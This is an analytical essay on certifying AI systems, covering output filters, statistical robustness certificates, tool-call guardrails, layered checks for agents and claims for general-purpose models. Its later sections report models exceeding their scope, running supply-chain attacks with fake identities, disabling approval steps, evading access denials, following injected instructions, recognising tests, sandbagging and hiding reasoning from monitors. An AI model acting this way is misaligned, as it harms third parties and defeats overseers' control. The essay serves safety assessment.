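An item counted as correct only if the large model chose the right short answer (yes, no or maybe) and the system would also have accepted the dataset's full written answer. The whole fall in the score therefore comes from rejections. Of the items that the large model got right, the system rejected about 35% under the stricter certificate and about 9% under the looser one. These scores test the filter on reference answers, but the system also distinguished well between medical and other topics in a separate experiment with answers that the large model wrote itself.

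Most forbidden responses had limits far below the domain certificate. With k set to reject 10% of in-domain text, 95% of the forbidden samples had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰. But the certificate must cover the response with the highest limit, so a few short or medical-sounding answers can determine the figure for the whole set. Allowing five attempts recovered some of the lost usefulness by roughly halving the false rejections for k above 2, while raising the limit only fivefold.

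### What the certificate leaves open

The certificate limits the probability of each forbidden response separately, not the total probability of leaving the domain. Emde and colleagues give the example of an operator who handles 10 requests a second, can tolerate one out-of-domain response a year, and should therefore certify at about 10⁻⁹. Ten requests a second is about 315 million a year, so any one forbidden response would appear at most about 0.3 times a year on average. But if the forbidden set contains 1,000 responses, the certificate allows up to about 315 forbidden responses a year in total. The true number would probably be far lower, because most responses have tighter limits than the worst one, but the certificate alone does not prove this.

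Adding up the limits for all forbidden responses would give a total limit. Emde and colleagues consider this infeasible because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length and nobody can describe the forbidden set exactly. Advice on tax fraud, for example, can be worded in an enormous number of ways, any of which would give the user the advice.

The certificate also depends on a finite sample of forbidden text. Emde and colleagues filtered the medical experiment's sample to remove answers that were not clearly off-topic, such as "10 million people every year", which could describe either tourists or patients. They also focused on answers of at least 10 tokens. In an experiment with computer-science news, repetitive strings had the highest probabilities, so they reported the 99.99th percentile as the maximum. These choices are understandable, but they exclude some of the responses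 for which the limit is weakest. An assessor can partly make up for this by choosing new forbidden texts and calculating their limits, which requires only the guide model and the formula.

Because the guide model does not use the prompt, it can accept an answer that fits the domain but not the question. For example, a guide model for a tax adviser could accept "Once a year" as an answer to how often to shower, because the same words are a reasonable answer about filing a return. Emde and colleagues suggest training the large model to repeat the question's subject in its answer, which would let the guide model detect that showers are off-topic.

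A wrong answer that uses the right medical vocabulary is a more serious problem for a hospital. The guide model may be unable to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, such as "restart warfarin" and "do not restart warfarin". Emde and colleagues accept that VALID probably cannot correct a model's behaviour within its domain, so the certificate is not evidence that a medical answer is true or harmless.

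An operational design domain restricts the conditions of use, whereas VALID restricts the model's outputs. VALID's limit holds regardless of the patient, user or record, which makes it robust against hostile prompts. However, an on-topic summary of a child's stay would pass the filter even though the discharge tool's domain covers only adults.

### Estimating failures over a declared range of inputs

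A certificate covering wrong answers must start by defining the inputs it applies to. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that an authority first publish the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of input variation, such as changes in wording or sensor noise, over which the system must meet it. The developer then tests the system against both. This would fill a gap in UL 4600, which lets developers set their own risk limit.

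The tests use a statistical method called RoMA. It takes an input that the network classifies correctly, makes many slightly altered copies, and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or do so after a standard transformation, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate how often a wrong answer would cross a set confidence threshold. An extension called gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs, averages the results and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality. The tester needs the network's confidence scores but not its weights.

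RoMA's estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1% on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, with about 300 neurons each. The estimates took under 16 minutes, whereas the exact method took hours.

The method works less well on language models. When the text contained random typing errors, the scores often failed the test for a normal distribution, so the formal guarantee no longer applied. The estimates of how many altered inputs the models handled correctly were still close, at 94.44% and 93.94% against true figures of 94.61% and 93.84%. An error of 0.17 percentage points hardly matters when about 6% of inputs fail, but it would be far too large for showing that only one in a billion does. Levy and Perl recommend narrowing or redefining the range of variation until the scores fit a normal distribution. Swapping words for others of similar meaning usually achieves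 this, but the certificate then doesn't cover typing errors.

Levy and Perl illustrate their framework with an emergency braking system and a limit of one failure in a billion operating hours. The example is a proof of concept with no measured failure rate, and the limit would be very hard to demonstrate. Hoeffding's inequality requires ln(200)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸) images, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁸, for a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence. At a million images a second, the test would take about 84,000 years. RoMA would also have to estimate a probability about six standard deviations from the mean, where a small departure from a normal distribution can change the result many times over. The developer would still have to convert the failure rate per image into one per hour.

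gRoMA is also limited to inputs that the network already classifies correctly. If a braking system misses 2% of pedestrians in undisturbed images, the calculation omits those images. The certificate therefore bounds how often a disturbance makes a correct answer wrong, and the developer needs a separate test for the error rate on undisturbed inputs. Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks and inputs outside the declared range, and rely on a runtime monitor to detect when the system has left that range.

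### Rules on what an agent may do

Many applications now use a language model as an *agent*, which can call functions of other software, known as *tools*, for example to cancel a booking or order a medicine. Each call has a fixed format, so an ordinary program can check it before the tool runs. Hong and colleagues call these checks *symbolic guardrails*, to distinguish them from checks made by a second language model.

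In an airline's system, for example, the software could refuse to cancel a ticket unless it belongs to the customer making the request. Other rules can:

- require the customer to log in before the agent uses any other tool
- keep information about other passengers from reaching the agent
- obtain the customer's confirmation through a fixed dialogue that the model does not control
- replace the model's text with a standard message after a cancellation

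Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security to find out how many real requirements such rules can enforce. Only five benchmarks included checkable rules for the agent as a whole, and all five concerned agents with a narrow job. The team analysed two of these, covering an airline service agent and an in-car voice assistant, and added a medical records assistant, for which language models wrote most of the policy. Rules could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements (74%), and 88 of those 93 needed only simple checks.

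They then ran the agents with and without the rules. In both cases the agent's instructions included the full policy.

| Agent | Model | Runs that broke a rule, without checks | Tasks completed, without checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline service | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
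| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks on, violations of these rules necessarily fell to zero, because the software rejects every call that breaks one. Task completion is the more informative measure, and the agents completed at least as many tasks with the checks on as with them off. The gains were statistically significant for the in-car and medical assistants but not for the airline agent. Hong and colleagues suggest that an error message explaining the refusal lets the model try a permitted action instead of finishing with the wrong one.

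Even without checks, newer models will probably break fewer rules, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4o. But a low failure rate is not enough for an operator who wants to rule out an action entirely, especially when users are hostile. GPT-5 without checks broke a rule in 62% of runs on 50 medical tasks designed to provoke violations.

Rules cannot enforce the remaining 26% of requirements, including some that matter a great deal in a hospital, such as inventing nothing, keeping a neutral tone and interpreting vague requests correctly. Writing an enforceable rule may also require expertise. Hong and colleagues left out ten medical rules because they lacked the knowledge to write them, such as the right dosage units for different drugs.

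A developer can sometimes replace a vague requirement with a stricter or cruder one that software can check. For example, an airline's policy might forbid the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". A program can enforce that rule, but a customer who writes "I want my money back for the hotel" would not be compensated until they replied with that exact word. The experiments avoided this problem because they used only requirements that were already precise enough to enforce.

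### Checking a plan against the state of the world

An agent that controls a robot can follow every rule about tool calls and still enter a room at the wrong moment. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single check can prevent all such failures, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. They propose three layers of checks and illustrate them with a care-home robot. A caregiver asks the robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, and bring water if needed.

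Before the robot observes anything, the *user layer* checks that the plan matches the request, that the caregiver has the authority to make that request, and that the plan follows the home's policies. For example, it would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on.

The *operational layer* uses sensor data to estimate the current state of the world, then checks whether that state is in the robot's ODD, the certified set of states. The ODD covers permissions and privacy as well as physical conditions. Staff are carrying out a clinical procedure in Room 15, so the layer blocks that visit. The corridor to Room 12 is dim but still within the ODD, provided the robot drives slowly. The layer can also restrict the robot in other ways, such as allowing it fewer tools or requiring it to stop sooner for a new check.

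The *functional layer* controls movement from moment to moment. It limits the force of the robot's arm and stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor. If moved furniture blocks the way in Room 18, it reports this to the layers above, which can revise the plan.

Each layer has an *assume-guarantee contract*: if its assumption holds, it delivers its guarantee with a stated probability. The user layer guarantees an authorised plan, which the operational layer assumes, and the operational layer guarantees a certified setting, which the functional layer assumes. If the three guarantees hold with probabilities p_U, p_O and p_F, then

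*probability that all three hold ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2.*

If each of the three layers works for 99% of plans, all three work together for at least 97%, whether or not they fail independently. A robot that carries out 50 plans a day could still average up to 1.5 failures a day.

Bensalem and colleagues also give what should be a sharper bound, which adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together. This bound is wrong when all three layers can fail at once. Suppose they always fail together, on 1% of plans. The robot is then safe on 99% of plans, but the formula gives 0.97 + 3 × 0.01, or 100%. Such joint failures are a realistic concern, because several layers may depend on the same language model, as Bensalem and colleagues themselves warn. An assessor should use the simple bound or their exact formula, which multiplies the probability for each layer given that the earlier layers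 have succeeded:

*p_U × p_O given U × p_F given O and U.*

In the example this is 0.99 × 1 × 1, which is correct.

Nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate these probabilities for language-model agents. Each step of an agent's work depends on the steps before it, so they are not independent trials, and replacing the model means estimating everything again. The operational layer can also make the wrong decision if its estimate of the world is wrong. For example, it would approve the visit to Room 15 if the robot failed to notice the procedure there. Bensalem and colleagues argue for their design but do not report measurements from a working system. They also leave open how much the checks would reduce the system's usefulness, which matters because a layer that blocked every plan would still satisfy its safety contract.

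### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it limits | Main assumptions | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID (Emde and colleagues) | The probability of each listed forbidden response, for any prompt | The guide model finds forbidden text improbable, and the sample represents the rest of the forbidden set | 15% of medical answers wrongly rejected at 10⁻⁵ |
| Statistical certificate (Levy and Perl) | How often declared variations spoil a correct answer | Scores follow a normal distribution, nobody attacks the system, and inputs in service resemble those in the test | Not measured; a cautious margin may fail a safe system |
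| Rules on tool calls (Hong and colleagues) | Particular actions, which the software blocks every time | The rules are correct, and no action bypasses them | No loss on three benchmarks; cruder rules may block valid requests |
| Three layers (Bensalem and colleagues) | The probability that a plan breaks policy, leaves the ODD or causes unsafe movement | The developer can estimate each layer's reliability, and it stays the same in service | Not measured; cautious layers may block useful plans |

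These methods limit different things, so a developer should choose based on which failure matters most. In the discharge tool, one such failure is a summary that recommends a new dose of blood thinner. VALID would probably accept it, because its guide model is trained on discharge summaries, which contain many doses. Rules on tool calls would prevent the model from ordering the drug, but not from writing the recommendation.

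A cruder rule could catch most of these recommendations. The software could copy the list of medicines directly from the patient's chart, let the model write only the narrative, and reject any narrative that contains a number followed by a unit of dose. It would also reject some legitimate narratives, such as one recording that a patient took 5 mg by mistake, and a doctor would have to write those by hand. Advice without a numeric dose, such as "double the evening tablet", would still pass, so the hospital would need to check a sample of accepted narratives to estimate how often this happens.

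## What can be claimed for a model whose uses are not listed

The discharge tool has one job, so its developer can at least argue about which requests belong to that job. A company has no single job to start from if it offers a chat assistant for any lawful use, or an agent with a web browser and a command line that does whatever the customer asks. An SAE Level 5 car has no list of conditions either, but it only drives, so an assessor can compare it with a skilled driver. An assessor can't make a similar comparison for a general-purpose model, because no one kind of worker does everything that people ask of it.

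### Tasks have no scale

Rainfall is measured on a scale, so a developer can interpolate between test points. If a shuttle stops safely in rain of 2 mm/h and 6 mm/h, it will probably do so at 4 mm/h. Tasks have no comparable scale, so an assessor who knows that a model can summarise a contract and translate a poem can't say which other tasks lie between those two.

One candidate boundary is task length, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. Length is a rough guide to difficulty but a poor guide to harm. Sorting a year of expense claims and rewriting a hospital's drug protocol might each take a day, but a mistake in the protocol could injure patients.

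A change of wording can also matter more than a change of task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated research task that the testing company Apollo Research used to check whether the model would falsify data labels. The model falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, it falsified none in 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 cases expected at the original rate. Any sensible list of tasks would put both versions under the same heading. A developer could add "the prompt explains the harm" as an attribute, but only after somebody had discovered that it mattered.

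The supplier can sample tasks instead of describing them. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models and had Astra redo the last step of each in a simulation. A monitor then flagged behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 tasks (0.063%), compared with 73 (0.135%) for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The sample gives the supplier something like an operational profile without an ODD, because it contains each kind of task about as often as staff request it, even if nobody has named the kinds. The resulting claim covers tasks like those of OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI warns that use outside the company differs. At the same rate, a million such tasks would produce about 630 flags, but nobody can use that figure to predict how many flags a law firm's tasks would produce.

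### An agent selects the conditions it meets next

An agent can open a web page, install a program or create an account, and each step changes what it has to deal with next. A shuttle cannot change the weather it drives in, and although a robotaxi chooses its route, it does so from a map that its operator has approved.

In September 2026, AISI published an evaluation of how far models would go beyond their assigned targets. It gave them difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident. The models could not reach any real systems, because other language models simulated the response to every action. AISI also switched off the classifiers designed to block such activity in the released product.

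Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. Such an attack tampers with software that other people will install. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra's actions included deceiving developers with fake identities and arguing against accurate security reviews from fake accounts.

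The system card gives counts from what appears to be an earlier round of the same evaluation. Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Writing the boundary down reduced the rate about thirtyfold but did not eliminate the behaviour, and the 95% upper limit on the remaining rate is still about 1.3% (6.3/500).

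Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A developer whose safety argument relies on the agent asking a person also needs evidence that a person will answer.

The formula for overall risk depends on p, the share of operation outside the domain. For a car, p depends largely on the weather and the town, but for an agent it also depends on the model. An operator who switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra in AISI's simulation would have seen p rise from 6.3% to 29.2% on the same task. An operator therefore has to measure p again for each new model.

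Agents have also acted outside their scope in real environments. AISI ran one of its hacking evaluations 122 times in July 2026 and found that an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 runs (about 8%). It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol with its classifiers off. According to AISI's technical paper, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, the attempts failed and AISI knows of no resulting harm. These were hacking challenges, so the 8% figure is not an estimate for office work.

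A newer model can be worse at staying in scope. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and tended to go beyond authorised tasks without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope.

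Neither report gives a rate, so we can't tell from them how much worse the model was, but they show why the problem is hard to remove by training. Customers want an agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle, and sometimes that obstacle is the boundary of its domain.

### A model that recognises the test

An assessor who tests a car's brakes in the rain assumes that they will work the same way in similar rain next month. But a language model may behave differently in a test than in service if it detects that it is being tested, even when every attribute in the written domain is the same. Researchers call this detection *evaluation awareness*.

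Apollo Research checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they were aware of being evaluated. At OpenAI's second-highest reasoning setting, Astra expressed this awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Given these high rates and the fact that it had only three days for its tests, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

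A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let q be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, and suppose that it fails at rate a in those runs and at rate u in the others. Then

*measured failure rate = q × a + (1 − q) × u.*

The failure rate in service is mostly u. If the model never fails when it recognises a test, then a is 0 and u equals the measured rate divided by (1 − q). With q at 50.6%, the true rate is about twice the measured one, and a developer could allow for that with a safety margin. But Apollo could count only the cases in which the model said it suspected a test. If the model recognised 99% of the tests, including those it recognised silently, the true rate would be 100 times the measured one.

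The error can also go the other way, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may attack a target it would otherwise leave alone. In AISI's evaluation, Astra often considered whether it was in a simulation, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the targets were not real, the 29.2% would be much weaker evidence about real networks. However, AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before going out of scope. This mistake would be as dangerous as indifference to the rules.

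Adding "the model does not believe that it is being tested" to the ODD does not solve the problem, because nobody can check that condition reliably and it is hard to create in a test. More realistic tests help to some extent. In OpenAI's replay of its staff's tasks, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, well below Apollo's figures but above the 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI left out the cases in which either model expressed awareness.

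Hiding a test from a capable agent is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent it had placed in a closed-off test environment had identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of a human operator, despite countermeasures. Monitoring real use avoids the need to hide a test, but it provides evidence only after people have started to rely on the model.

### Certifying only the applications

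Given these difficulties, one could certify only applications, as Khlaaf proposes. The best argument for this is that a model harms nobody until someone uses it. A hospital has to test its discharge tool on its own cases whatever the supplier claims about the model, so a general certificate would save it little work.

This is persuasive for the discharge tool, but many uses have no application developer to make the claim. Someone who asks a chat assistant about chest pain at home has not bought a certified medical product, and someone planning a cyberattack will not provide a hazard table for that use. An agent sold for "any office work" is an application, but its developer would face the same unlisted uses as the model's supplier.

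A government could adopt a restrictive default and forbid every use that nobody has certified. That might be reasonable for medical treatment or air traffic control, but it would be absurd for drafting a wedding speech, and it would end most of the general-purpose use for which people buy these models.

Habli and colleagues want a safety case to connect arguments about the model's capabilities, which they call "upstream", with arguments about its use in a particular system, which they call "downstream", rather than choose between them. They describe the upstream work on large-scale risks as essential, but object that it has developed almost entirely apart from the ordinary harms of particular products.

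### Claims about named harms

Laboratories that develop the most advanced models already make upstream claims. Instead of listing the conditions of use, they name a harm:

*For harm H, whatever the user asks, the model adds a risk of at most r.*

In practice, they usually replace r with a described level of capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks, has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached it because, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says severe harm could follow if malicious people used the model or if the model itself took unauthorised action.

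This approach is attractive because the list of catastrophic harms is much shorter than the list of uses. If a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, its developer can claim, without knowing what people will ask, that no request will produce that help. In November 2024, AISI published a template for this kind of "inability" argument, for use in a safety case that a model lacks offensive cyber capabilities. Researchers call safety cases for the most advanced models *frontier safety cases*.

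An inability argument no longer holds once the model becomes capable. After Astra crossed the threshold, OpenAI had to rely on safeguards such as classifiers, monitoring and restricted access. A claim based on safeguards holds only while they are working, so it again depends on operating conditions. AISI had turned the classifiers off when it measured its 29.2% figure, so that figure does not refute a claim about the protected product. For the same reason, good results with the classifiers on would not support a claim about a stolen copy without them.

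The safeguards may also fail. In February 2026, AISI described an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak is a way of getting round a model's safeguards on many different requests.

Evaluation awareness especially weakens inability arguments, because they depend on the model failing a test, and a model that recognised the test might fail on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to underperform, could do so without detection by the company's specialised monitors. This doesn't show that Astra would underperform without being instructed to. Even so, an assessor should want more than a low score before accepting that a model cannot do something, such as evidence that skilled testers tried hard to get its best performance.

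The EU's AI Act also organises its strictest duties for general-purpose models around harms. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate the models, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, lists four risks that providers who follow it must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model.

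Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that systemic risks threaten things such as public health, safety or fundamental rights, and that their harms can spread rapidly from a model to the products built on it. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though smaller models can qualify on other grounds, such as their capabilities. Authorities can check this threshold more easily than a list of uses, but it measures the amount of computation used in training and gives no information about any particular use.

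A laboratory can do all this well and still have no evidence about the hospital's summaries, because leaving out a blood thinner is not one of the named harms. Habli and colleagues also complain that work on this subject rarely defines "capability". Without a definition, an assessor cannot easily decide whether evidence about one capability, such as finding flaws in browsers, applies to another, such as finding them in industrial controls.

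### Limiting what the agent is permitted to do

Permissions are easier to define than tasks or capabilities. For example, the developer of a hypothetical agent that pays a company's suppliers might write the following domain.

| Permission | Limit |
|---|---|
| Network | The company's accounts system and its bank; no other address |
| Tools | Read invoices, make payments, send questions to the accounts team |
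| Credentials | One account of its own, which expires after eight hours |
| Payments | Up to €500 each and 20 a day, only to suppliers on file |
| Own settings | No power to change its permissions or start other agents |

Ordinary software can enforce each line and refuse everything else. The developer can then claim that wrong payments will cost the company at most 20 × €500 = €10,000 a day. This claim needs no list of tasks. As long as the software enforces the limits, the claim holds whatever the agent reads or decides to do, and whether or not the agent believes it is being tested.

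This is close to what Bloomfield and Rushby call the dependability perspective, in which an assessor places little or no trust in the AI component and relies on the guards around it. They contrast it with attempts to establish that the component itself is trustworthy.

But the permissions in force may differ from the documented ones. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave two models more access to a simulated network than AISI had intended. In July 2026, according to Help Net Security, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations after a misconfiguration connected a test environment to the open internet. In an OpenAI training run, an agent got through a gap in the network restrictions. AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI specialise in testing such models, so an ordinary company should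 not assume that it will do better. An assessor should read the settings and also attempt the forbidden actions from inside the agent's environment.

The last line of the table addresses an event in OpenAI's simulation. A user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to repair failing code and merge the repairs under certain conditions. Astra enabled every action available through the helper's connections and turned off the approval step for each one. An agent's own limits don't bound the harm it can cause if it can create a second agent with wider permissions.

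Agents may also find a channel that the developer did not list. OpenAI gave models a browsing task without an internet connection, but left a simulated message board in the browser's stored files that encouraged them to misbehave. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed its instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed its instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke the behaviour, so the rates are weak evidence about normal use. Still, the limit on network access did not prevent the messages from reaching the agent. AISI warns that such isolation may become less reliable as models get better at escaping.

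Even perfectly enforced limits can allow harm. The payment agent could pay 20 forged invoices every day if the forger were a supplier on file. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read customer records and send email can leak the records. An agent with 30 tools has 435 pairs to consider, plus sequences of three or more.

How much usefulness an agent loses under tight limits depends on its job. The payment agent loses almost nothing by being unable to browse the web. An agent sold for any task would lose much of its value, so its supplier can't set tight limits for all customers and must leave each to set its own. This brings back much of the work of certifying applications, but with limits that software can enforce.

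### Evidence about the model's aims

All these approaches leave the model's own tendencies largely unexamined. Some alignment researchers want evidence about the model's aims, meaning what it is disposed to pursue and to avoid. Such evidence could help explain why a model stayed within its scope in, say, 500 test runs, for example because it is disposed to respect what people have authorised. If an assessor could establish this, it would justify more confidence than the other approaches do in how the model would behave on tasks nobody had listed, on networks nobody had tested, and in situations it did not mistake for a test.

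A model's behaviour alone cannot establish its aims. A model that respects limits and one that respects them only when it detects signs of being watched will behave identically in any test where both detect such signs.

Developers therefore check whether good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. In one test, OpenAI placed a tempting but unauthorised target near some very difficult hacking tasks. It had not built any training exercises to imitate this test. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the target in 55.4% of cases, and Astra did so in none. In another test, the models met a restriction, such as a message denying access. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

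These results suggest that Astra has a stronger disposition to respect boundaries. But AISI's supply-chain evaluation ranked the two models in the opposite order, at 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both sets of results may be accurate, since the tests used different targets and instructions. However, if the ranking reverses between two hacking tests, an assessor cannot infer a general disposition from either. The results might not conflict if Astra attacked AISI's targets only because it had recognized that they were simulated. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI was running further experiments to investigate this.

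Another source of evidence is the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI uses monitors to check this text for signs of misbehaviour, but these were harder to find in Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra tended to write shorter reasoning that left out what the monitor needed, and it had more control over what its reasoning contained. In one test, Astra shortened its reasoning disproportionately when told that a monitor was reading it. OpenAI is investigating alternatives, including methods that examine activity inside the network. For now, an assessor can use written reasoning to discover bad intentions, but finding nothing suspicious in it is weak evidence that the model's intentions are good.

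Khlaaf raises a different objection, which would apply even if researchers could read a model's aims perfectly. In safety engineering, a system can do exactly what its makers intended and still cause harm. In her example, one requirement sets a self-driving car's goal, which is to move into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 m/s².

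A model that sincerely aims to help patients may still omit a drug because it misread a chart. Evidence about a model's aims could support a claim that it will not knowingly exceed its authority, but tests would still be needed to measure how often it makes mistakes.

### One fault in many certified applications

Suppose 100 hospitals each certify their own discharge tool, all built on the same version of a model. Each tool has a 1% chance per year of a fault that removes drugs from many summaries before anyone notices. If the faults are independent, an average of one hospital a year is affected, and the chance that 20 or more are affected in one year is practically zero. If the only cause is a flaw in the shared model, each hospital's certificate is just as true and the average is still one hospital a year, but that average comes from a 1% chance that all 100 are affected at once.

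*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to consider whether correlated failures across high-stakes uses could have severe or catastrophic effects. It also recommends that each organisation do the risk assessments for which it has better information than others in the supply chain. A hospital does not know which other hospitals use the same model, so the supplier is usually better placed to look for shared faults.

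The other kinds of claim do not remove this problem. A claim about named harms covers the missing drugs only if the list includes such errors. The AI Act's broad definition of systemic risk might include them, because they affect public health and spread through products, but none of the four risks in the code of practice obviously does. The losses that permission limits allow also need to be added up. If 1,000 companies use the payment agent and one forged instruction works on every copy, the maximum loss is €10 million a day, although each company's claim of €10,000 remains correct. A mistaken conclusion about the model's aims would also be wrong for every copy.

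Aviation authorities can ground every aircraft of a type when one of them turns out to have a dangerous design fault, because they know which aircraft belong to that type. An authority that certified AI applications would likewise need a register of the model version each application uses, and suppliers would have to keep old versions unchanged or report every update. The authority could then suspend all the applications affected by a fault at once.

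In a suspension, every hospital would need its fallback at the same time. One hospital can bring in extra doctors for a week to write summaries by hand, but 100 hospitals may compete for the same doctors. A hospital could keep a second tool ready, built on another supplier's model, but this would help only if that model did not have the same fault. The two models might share the fault, since suppliers often train on much of the same public text. To check for this, the hospital could run both tools on the same old records and count how often both omit the same drug.
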